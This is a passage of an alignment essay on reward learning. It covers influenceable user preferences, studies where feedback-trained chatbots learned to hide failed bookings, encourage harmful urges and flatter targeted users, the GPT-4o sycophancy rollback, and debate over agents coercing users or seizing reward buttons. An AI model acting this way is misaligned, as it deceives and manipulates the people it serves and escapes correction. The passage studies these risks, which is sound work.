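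An agent that treats the true reward as a hidden fact, as in an assistance game, can prepare for several possible corrections. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its only reason to affect the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This influence is usually welcome, though it might include interrogating the user. The agent may also ignore a correction it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning rule, so that people can replace the rule if it causes trouble.

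Sensors need separate protection. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The proposed solution is to reward the agent for what it believes about the diamonds instead of what the camera shows, since an agent that taped up the pictures should know they are fake. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly.

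All these results assume that the intended task is fixed. They also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is false if, for example, a user reads its weights and changes the training in response. The results therefore give good protection against file tampering, but much less against an assistant that changes what its user wants.

### When the person's reward function changes

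*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models that case with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a set $\Theta$ of states of mind that the person could be in, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. A transition rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person together:

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

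In an assistance game, the true $\theta$ never changes and the problem is to find it. When $\theta$ can change, a problem remains even if the designers know its value at every moment, because they still have to decide which value to use when evaluating each action.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob scores this at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a believer, and a believer scores it at +100. Suppose that showing nothing scores 0 and returns Bob to his original view. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of five steps, the total depends entirely on who judges it:

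| Which preferences judge the steps | Total | Best policy | Main fault of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | −500 | Show nothing | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Those he has at each moment | +300 | Show them | Lets later approval pay for influence he objected to |
| His final ones | +500 | Show them | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those he would have had at each moment without the system | −500 | Show nothing | Rules out improvements he would not have reached alone |
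| His present ones, looking one step ahead | −100 for the first step | Show nothing | Misses harm that comes later |
| All of them, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | −500 or +500 | Show nothing | May forbid everything except inaction |

If Bob starts as a believer, the best policy as judged by his initial preferences is to keep him one, even though that standard looks safest. Collecting new feedback might not help, because he would ask for more of the same. The standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

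Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In Bob's case, the influence reduces reward by 100 once and then adds 100 at every later step, so its net effect is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The paper proves a more general result for two reward functions with an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be before, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

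No single planning horizon removes every bad incentive. Short-sighted systems seem preferable in one respect, because they cannot carry out a slow campaign to influence people or wait for it to work. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The paper argues that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles judging by final preferences, because people rate a response after reading it. Anything that makes them see the response more favourably, including flattery and omission, can then raise its rating.

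### What models learn from simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round the latest version talked to simulated users, the best- and worst-rated conversations became good and bad examples, and training on those examples produced the next version. Another language model played the users. The simulation made approval easy to win by harmful means in four settings:

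| Setting | What tended to win approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot hears about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Supporting the urge | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A booking assistant's tool fails, which the user cannot see | Hiding the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Play down the drawbacks |
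| A user asks a political question that hints at their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the algorithm explored only through random variation in the model's replies. Training also significantly increased the behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a further test with the therapy chatbot, only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 percent from their background details and encouraged only them. Feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid raters mainly because it allows this kind of targeting. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

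The obvious precautions worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even as its scores on standard safety tests improved. Having a separate model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

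The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions are unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how much real feedback is exploitable. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour clearly worse. The results are strong evidence that models learn to deceive and encourage people within a conversation, but little evidence about whether a model would learn to reshape someone's preferences over months.

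### GPT-4o in April 2025

A real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, whose release finished on 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

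OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely causes of the model's sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

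The checks before release had the same flaw. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though counting approval cannot reveal that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

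The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI has not published a test that separates their effect from that of the other changes, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users tire of flattery, but not with Bob, who is satisfied as long as he remains a believer. The later account adds a more useful change, which lets doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial numbers are good.

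Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about learning from real users. They argue that reward hacking is less likely to get past people trying to get work done than past a benchmark, so each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. In one trial of Composer, the share of its edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The argument is fairly convincing for code, which fails visibly when it is wrong, but much weaker for personal advice, because flattered users see no problem to report.

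### How approval turns into agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in people's ratings can grow during training. If training maximises reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees 1 point higher than every answer that corrects the user. With $\beta=1$, training raises the rate of agreement to 54 percent. If the corrections score 1 point higher instead, the rate falls to 14 percent.

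Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and correction scored higher on most of the rest. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

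They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 point brings agreement back to exactly 30 percent, and they prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained policy as little as possible. However, this method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model in training may find the detector's mistakes. They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. This is always the case for an agent that learns from its own user, so the conjecture is worth testing directly.

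Models can also become sycophantic without training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before, during and after the later stages of training. Even the models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards an answer that the prompt claimed was right, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training gave way to objections more often than the model it came from, including versions that had learned only from example answers rather than from ratings.

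### Evidence from real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated ratings to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

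In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response. These findings support the simulations' central assumption that some people approve of answers that may harm them. They do not show that training on the ratings caused the behaviour, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

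Influence can also build up across many users, even if no model singles out a vulnerable person. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. In each pair, one model's audience was 90 percent Democrats and the other's was 90 percent Republicans. The paired models then gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model family. An earlier experiment found that people's politics predict which AI system they choose, so each model could attract users whose feedback pushes it further in the same direction.

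Pooling feedback from everyone reduced the disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 percent in a small test with one run per condition. The 90 percent audiences were deliberately extreme, and the full loop has appeared only in a simulation. Pooling can also make it harder for an agent to learn what one particular user wants.

### Deciding which influence is acceptable

Removing influence altogether, as some of these proposals aim to do, cannot be the standard, because people often want an assistant to change them. A tutor has failed if the student's beliefs stay the same, as has a therapist whose patient feels exactly as before. In most of the examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a system that must not affect the person's reward function at all can only remain inactive.

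A better one needs more than the numbers in the table. Every figure could stay the same if Bob's conspiracy theories were replaced with swimming lessons for an adult who is afraid of water, dreads the first lesson and loves the later ones. Yet most people would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy theories.

One narrower rule would forbid only manipulation, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The rule would allow the swimming lessons and forbid hiding a failed booking by talking the traveller out of the trip. It deals less well with flattery, because a model that learned to flatter by earning approval for it may have no objective that anyone could disclose.

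Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by the result of an interaction rather than the method of influence. An interaction disempowers people, in their view, if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. This does not include losing the ability to navigate by the stars because a phone does it better, or choosing to defer to someone. It is hard to tell which values are a person's own after an assistant has been shaping them for months. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's preferences while the system appears only to serve them.

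The objection that help also changes people is right about the general rule, but it justifies very little of the behaviour in the experiments. Inventing a booking and hiding a drug's risks are wrong on any of these accounts, and developers can test for both without a theory of legitimate change. Slow changes brought about by true statements are harder to judge. Requiring consent in advance distinguishes the swimmer, who signed up before the first lesson, from Bob, who never asked to become a believer. But it makes initial preferences decisive, so it would also exclude good changes that nobody thought to ask for.

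## Reward functions adjusted to serve a higher-level objective

Some designs separate the reward function that guides an agent from the standard used to judge its results. One example is a fitness assistant that adjusts the weights it gives to steps, sleep and heart rate to raise its user's satisfaction. The weighted sum is the inner reward function, and satisfaction is the outer objective.

### Why a different inner reward can help

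Suppose the outer objective is the user's total satisfaction over ten weeks, but the assistant can plan only one week ahead. Easy walks bring a satisfaction of 5 every week. Strength training brings 4 in each of the first three weeks, while the user is sore, and 8 in every week after that. The ten-week total is 68 for strength training and 50 for walks.

An assistant that directly maximises satisfaction compares 4 for strength training with 5 for walks each week, and always chooses walks. If the designers add a bonus of 2 to the inner reward for a week of strength training, it compares 6 with 5 and chooses the training. It then earns 68 by the outer objective, which does not count the bonus.

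Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this idea in a series of papers from around 2010, and called the search for the best inner reward the optimal-reward problem:

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\mid \text{agent }A\text{ pursues }R\right]$$

Here $F(h)$ is the outer score of a history $h$, $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions the designers are considering, and $A$ is a particular agent with all its limitations. For an agent with no limitations, no reward works better than $F$ itself. A limited agent may do better with a different reward, which can make up for a short planning horizon or too little exploration. Similarly, in evolution, an inborn fear of heights helps an animal survive because learning about cliffs by falling off them would kill it.

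The bonus rewards a means as if it were an end, a confusion that Marklund and colleagues warn about. It is useful only because it suits this assistant and this user. If an injury kept the user's satisfaction with strength training at 4, the bonus would lead the assistant to keep choosing it, for a total satisfaction of 40 over the ten weeks instead of the 50 that walks would bring. Even an assistant that could plan all ten weeks would make this mistake, because the bonus would raise the training's total reward to 60. The inner reward therefore needs regular checks against the outer objective.

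### Differentiating through the update

One way to find a good inner objective is to train a separate agent on each candidate, but this is slow. Meta-gradient learning instead calculates how a small change to the inner objective would have changed the outer result. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, applied it during a single training run. Their algorithm, FRODO, repeats four steps:

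1. It holds the inner objective's parameters, $\eta$, fixed and makes several updates to the agent's parameters, which go from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
2. It collects new experience and uses it to measure the outer loss $L$ of the updated agent.
3. It works out how $\eta$ affected that loss, using the chain rule: $\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial\eta}=\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial\theta'}\,\dfrac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}$.
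4. It changes $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss.

Suppose a user is happiest with five hours of exercise a week. The schedule $\theta$ is three hours and the inner target $\eta$ is four. Each update moves the schedule halfway to the target, so $\theta'$ is 3.5. The outer loss, the squared distance from five hours, is then 2.25. At this point the loss falls at a rate of 3 per hour added to the schedule, and each hour added to the target adds half an hour to the schedule. The loss therefore falls at a rate of 1.5 per hour added to the target. With a step size of 0.4, the target rises to 4.6. The next update moves the schedule to 4.05 hours, and the loss drops to about 0.9.

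The algorithm must know how its own updates work, but it doesn't need a formula describing the user, because it can estimate the outer loss from experience. One weakness is that it looks only a few updates ahead. If it measured satisfaction only within the first three weeks, strength training would look like a mistake, and the algorithm would learn the same short-sightedness that the inner reward is meant to correct.

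FRODO learns the update target, the number towards which the agent moves its forecasts of future reward, without changing the reward function. Researchers normally write a formula for this target, such as the next reward plus the forecast of later rewards. Xu and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network and used a conventional reinforcement-learning objective as the higher-level objective. They note that other researchers had already used meta-gradients to adjust extra rewards that guide an agent's learning.

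In a simple game, the agent had to catch a falling pellet, and each inner update could use only three consecutive moves. Looking three moves ahead is not enough for this game, but FRODO learned to play perfectly by using forecasts in place of events beyond those moves. In another test, one of the rewards switched back and forth during training. FRODO's predictions adapted faster than a standard method's and were more accurate at every setting of that method that Xu and colleagues tried.

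They then trained separate agents on 57 Atari games. FRODO started more slowly than a strong conventional algorithm but eventually achieved a higher median score, in runs of up to about 16 billion frames. It also needed an added rule that encouraged consistent predictions. This is good evidence that an agent can improve its own way of learning during a run, though doing so took a lot of experience.

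Junhyuk Oh, one of FRODO's developers, was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at DeepMind trained many agents in many environments and used their combined experience to improve one shared update rule. The rule outperformed existing ones on the Atari games and also did well on tests that were not used to discover it.

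These systems improve how an agent pursues a score but leave the score itself unchanged. In CoastRunners, where an agent scored more by circling in a lagoon, a successful meta-gradient method would probably make the agent learn to circle sooner.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

If the available score is wrong, the outer signal has to come from somewhere else. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes it from people's comparisons. Its method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

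$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g$$

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward function. A person then compares this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. The algorithm refits $g$ to all the comparisons so far and begins the next round.

A correction can usually fit a comparison in more than one way. Under the fitness assistant's original weights, dawn runs scored 12 and lunchtime walks 10.8. If the user prefers the walks, the correction could raise their score or lower the score for runs, in either case by more than 1.2. The method favours lowering the score for runs, because reward hacking usually exploits something that the proxy overrates. Where the proxy already matches the user's preference, the method keeps the correction close to zero. The method relaxes both tendencies over time, in case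 the proxy has other kinds of error.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests the method on four simulated tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What an agent trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts saving money first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
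| Control self-driving cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars cannot merge |
| Water tomatoes | Makes tomatoes look watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch, learning a correction in the ordinary way, and penalising the agent for straying from the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, the new method did much better than all of them on every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. With more comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. It also beat the reference policy each time and still performed well when that policy was random.

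Starting from a flawed reward function therefore seems better than starting from nothing, at least when the designer got most of it right. However, each result averages only three runs, and a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. A doctor comparing two insulin records would have to judge 5,760 steps of treatment in each. Very long training on the corrected insulin reward also eventually made performance worse, so the repair was incomplete.

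### Choosing rewards as the agents respond

A reward setting can also become worse because the agents have changed. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied this with two copies of a small coding model. One, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, can write a test intended to expose a bug. The researchers first wrote down how much they valued each outcome:

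| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| The program is correct and the auditor accepts it | 1.0 |
| The program is wrong and the auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| The solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| The program is correct but the auditor objects | −0.3 |
| The program is wrong and the auditor misses it | −1.0 |

This table is the outer objective. The inner rewards are whatever numbers lead the two agents to produce valuable outcomes. They are hard to work out because each agent responds to the other.

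Suppose the solver gains 1 from giving a plausible wrong answer, and its reward is 4 lower if the auditor catches it. Good answers then pay only if the auditor checks more than 25 percent of the time. Suppose also that the auditor earns 3 for catching an error, pays 1 for each check, and loses another 1 for a false alarm. If $p$ is the share of good answers, a check is worth

$$3(1-p)-p-1=2-4p$$

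The auditor benefits from checking only when fewer than half of the answers are good. If the solver improves, the auditor loses its reason to check, and the solver can go back to guessing. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under ordinary assumptions, no fixed set of rewards in a model like this leads the agents to a stable state.

How well a reward setting works therefore depends on the training that came before it. A heavy penalty for wrong answers works well while the auditor is checking but does little once the auditor has stopped. Agarwal and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to choose among eight settings during training. They train the solver and then the auditor under the chosen setting, and score the results on separate problems using the table of values. The algorithm mostly picks settings that have done well but still tries uncertain ones. It gives old results less weight because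 they came from agents that behaved differently.

Over 80 rounds, the share of samples in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. It stayed at about 60 percent under either of two fixed reward settings and when the solver trained alone. One of those fixed settings finished among the highest-rated of the search's eight options, yet agents trained only on that setting never achieved a positive value. This suggests that the order of the settings matters, but Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once.

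The improvement carried over only partly to 400 problems from another benchmark. The solver gave wrong programs on 57 percent of them, compared with 84 percent under the simpler fixed setting. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems, and its overall value was lower than the original model's.

The bandit algorithm measures results after a whole round of training, but it can choose only from a predefined list of settings. Meta-gradients can adjust thousands of parameters at once, but they account for only the next few updates.

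### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton want to use a two-level design for general-purpose assistants. They object to rewards based on an expert's judgment of an action before its result is known, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded signals, which are quantities measured in the world, such as heart rate, sales or exam results. A user's report can also be a grounded signal if it describes a consequence, such as how tired the user feels after exercise.

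No single signal would suit every request. In the proposal, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. For someone who wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be their exam results. The network is then fine-tuned on the user's satisfaction, so it can change which signals it uses and how it combines them. A few ratings could guide a great deal of learning because the signals can be much more frequent. For example, a watch may record thousands of heartbeats in a week.

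Silver and Sutton apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern would change the reward function before this happened. They compare this adjustment to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole, and they say it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

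In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver said that the system's overall goal would be to support human well-being, and that it would choose a different combination of signals as soon as the paperclips began to cause distress. Silver added, "We're not there yet," and said that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

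Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. According to Kahn, it aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, and Oh now leads that work. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, Huang and Lin describe a system that would learn everything from its own experience, without imitating people. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which also aims to build agents that learn continually from experience, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These stated aims are not evidence that the reward design works.

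### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that learning from experience will probably produce very capable ones. But Byrnes objects to the reward design, starting with the individual signals. An agent rewarded for a user's steps, sleep and heart rate could force the user to exercise, drug the user to sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could steal money in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner.

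Byrnes argues that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not solve the problem, because a capable agent could force the user to give good ratings. If the reward depended on signs of distress and happiness, the agent could alter people to show less distress. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had already learned milder ways to win approval.

Byrnes then considers the full two-level design. On Byrnes's reading, which Byrnes admits may be wrong, the user has something like a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a small learning system uses them to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals. Byrnes argues that if every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help, and calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton also suggest viewing user feedback as the agent's only real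 objective, with the network's reward as a means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent would then have a direct reason to coerce the user.

A flawed reward function can still be useful for a while, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of the recommendation system. Choosing among bad reward functions therefore fails only if the agent does serious damage before the next change or prevents that change, and the snake pit argument has to assume that at least one of these will happen. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to do both, and argues that developers' usual practice of correcting agents between runs will eventually fail for the same reason.

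One remedy Byrnes considers, rewarding only short-term results, would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another, defining the signals more carefully, would block particular tricks, but the agent would look for others. Byrnes still thinks a good reward function probably exists, since many people are both capable and kind, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

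Sutton replied on X the next day, and Byrnes responded there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat is a property of AI systems or something that people project onto systems that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton's own paper reasons about future systems from their algorithms, and that critics can do the same. At a 2023 event that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued that it may one day be desirable, or even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy. That argument is about what people should aim for, and it does not show that satisfaction ratings would keep an agent's reward function on course.

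The case for the proposal is strongest when the assistant has little power. An assistant that can only suggest exercise plans cannot force anyone to run, and its user will notice most bad plans within weeks. If its reward function changes every Sunday, many faults will last only a few days, whereas a fixed reward function would keep them. Under these conditions the proposal is probably an improvement, and the objections about coercion apply to much more powerful agents.

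A commenter on the post offers another reason for hope. Agents that game their rewards also do poor work, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes doubts this, and describes a person who presses a reward button only after checking that a project has succeeded, for instance that the money is in the bank. This method could produce profitable agents without making them care about anyone, and it would work until an agent could seize the button. Byrnes adds that it would not work for alignment research, because people can be convinced by wrong answers and would reward them.

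### Errors in the outer objective

Delaying the reward helps only if the outer objective is right, and even a short list of values can contain a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues wanted the solver to decline rather than give a wrong answer. But their table gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for declining. If the auditor catches a share $c$ of the errors, a program that is certain to be wrong has an expected value of

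$$0.5c-(1-c)=1.5c-1$$

This is more than 0.1 whenever the auditor catches more than about 73 percent of the errors. With an auditor that good, the inner rewards that score best by this standard would encourage the solver to submit programs that are sure to fail. More rounds of search would not reveal the mistake, because the search measures success by the same table. A person could find it by reading the table or by noticing how many wrong programs the solver submits.

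Satisfaction is harder to inspect than a table of five numbers. Low ratings from a tired user can correct a weight on sleep that is too low, but a plan that slowly damages a knee may earn high ratings until the knee hurts. The watch might record a change in the user's stride much earlier, but nothing would train the network to give that change any weight. Designers could add another level that checks the ratings against the user's health a year later. That would catch the knee injury, but late, and they would still have to define health.

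## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose the fitness user's knee never heals. From a health check a year later, the assistant would learn to give knee pain more weight in its reward function, but no plan it then recommended could repair the knee. The permanent injury is a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. Learning from consequences works only if the agent and the people it serves are still well enough afterward to use what the agent learned.

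### Regret and traps

Learning theorists use regret to measure how much reward an agent misses while it learns. Regret is the difference between the total reward the agent can expect and the total that the best policy would earn in the same environment. Suppose the best exercise plan is worth 9 points a week, and the assistant spends its first three weeks on plans worth 6. Its regret is 9 points. If it then settles on the best plan, its regret stops growing, and averages 0.9 points a week after ten weeks and 0.09 after a hundred. Guarantees for online learning are usually similar. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so an agent with such a guarantee can try everything and its average regret per step will still fall towards zero.

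The guarantee fails in environments with traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, action $a$ earns 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. If an agent that does not know which environment it is in starts with $a$, it gets the full reward in the first environment but loses 1 point per step forever in the second. If it tosses a coin instead, it can expect to lose about half the available reward in either one, and its average loss per step does not shrink however long it runs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

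Most theoretical work avoids the problem. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others divide its life into episodes and return it to the start after each one, which is reasonable for an Atari game. A third approach compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell is performing optimally, because it can do no better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop trying random actions.

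Small risks add up quickly. If each untried action has an independent 1 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred trials is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If each trial carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 300 trials is 95 percent. To keep the total risk over a hundred trials below 5 percent, the risk per trial would have to be about 1 in 2,000. An agent could not measure a risk that small by experiment without a good chance of causing the disaster it was trying to avoid.

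Even if an agent that is still learning its goal knows exactly which of its actions are permanent, it may not know which of them matter, because the reward function determines what counts as a loss. Suppose the assistant's reward function counts only steps, and the assistant persuades the user to give up a place at a swimming club with a five-year waiting list. That function records no loss, and by the time the assistant learns that the user loves swimming, the user has already lost the place.

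### When correcting afterwards is enough

In 2021, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from human comparisons, described a class of situations in which these problems matter little. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

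If conditions change and the system starts making bad decisions, retraining on those decisions will eventually correct it. They do little harm in the meantime because each decision matters little. Developers therefore do not have to anticipate difficult cases and can train on them as they arise. If the system still behaves badly after retraining, the feedback is probably at fault, so the main remaining problem is making the feedback good enough.

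The argument suits online objective learning well. The reward function would only have to be right about the kind of thing the agent is doing now, rather than everything it might ever do.

To state the condition formally, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system makes decision $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as people want from then on. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change this value. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision can affect later ones. Over $T$ decisions, the aim is to lose no more than roughly

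$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always behaves as people want. Suppose each decision can gain or lose at most 1 point and the delay is 10 decisions. Leaving out constants, the permitted loss over a million decisions is 10,000 points, or 1 percent of what is at stake. If one decision could lose 100,000 points, the permitted loss would be a billion points, and the guarantee would be worthless.

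The derivation is short. Write $y_t$ for the system's actual decision and $y_t^*$ for the one people would want. Since $U_t$ assumes good behaviour after step $t$, the value after the actual decision equals the value of going on to make a good one, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The total loss is then the sum of the losses on single decisions:

$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right]$$

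Standard results for online learning bound sums of this kind only when the loss is convex, and so has no false low points where training could get stuck. Neural networks do not meet this condition. Christiano expects retraining to work about as well for them in practice, which is plausible but unproven. The derivation also needs feedback that reflects the true $U_t$, but some effects take years to appear.

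Christiano says the assumption holds only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, and that the formula is meaningful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Low stakes do not guarantee safety, because even if safeguards slow every large change, the situation could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Retraining would not stop this if people approved each step, as Bob came to approve of conspiracy theories.

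Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has objected to the idea that continued learning makes a system safer. At any step $t$, a system that learns online is equivalent to one that trained on all the earlier steps and then went into use. The next update can change what the system does at step $t+1$, but by definition no later step can repair a catastrophe. In Hubinger's view, the main difference is that developers usually isolate a system during ordinary training, whereas one that learns in use is already acting on the world, which makes online learning more dangerous.

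One reply to Hubinger's objection is that the low-stakes argument already sets unrecoverable acts aside for separate treatment. Another is that many disasters have warning signs. If the knee aches for a month before it fails, an assistant that updates every Sunday has four chances to change the plan, while one with a fixed reward function has none. The objection applies in full only where the disaster is the first sign of trouble, or where an agent behaves well until it can block further updates.

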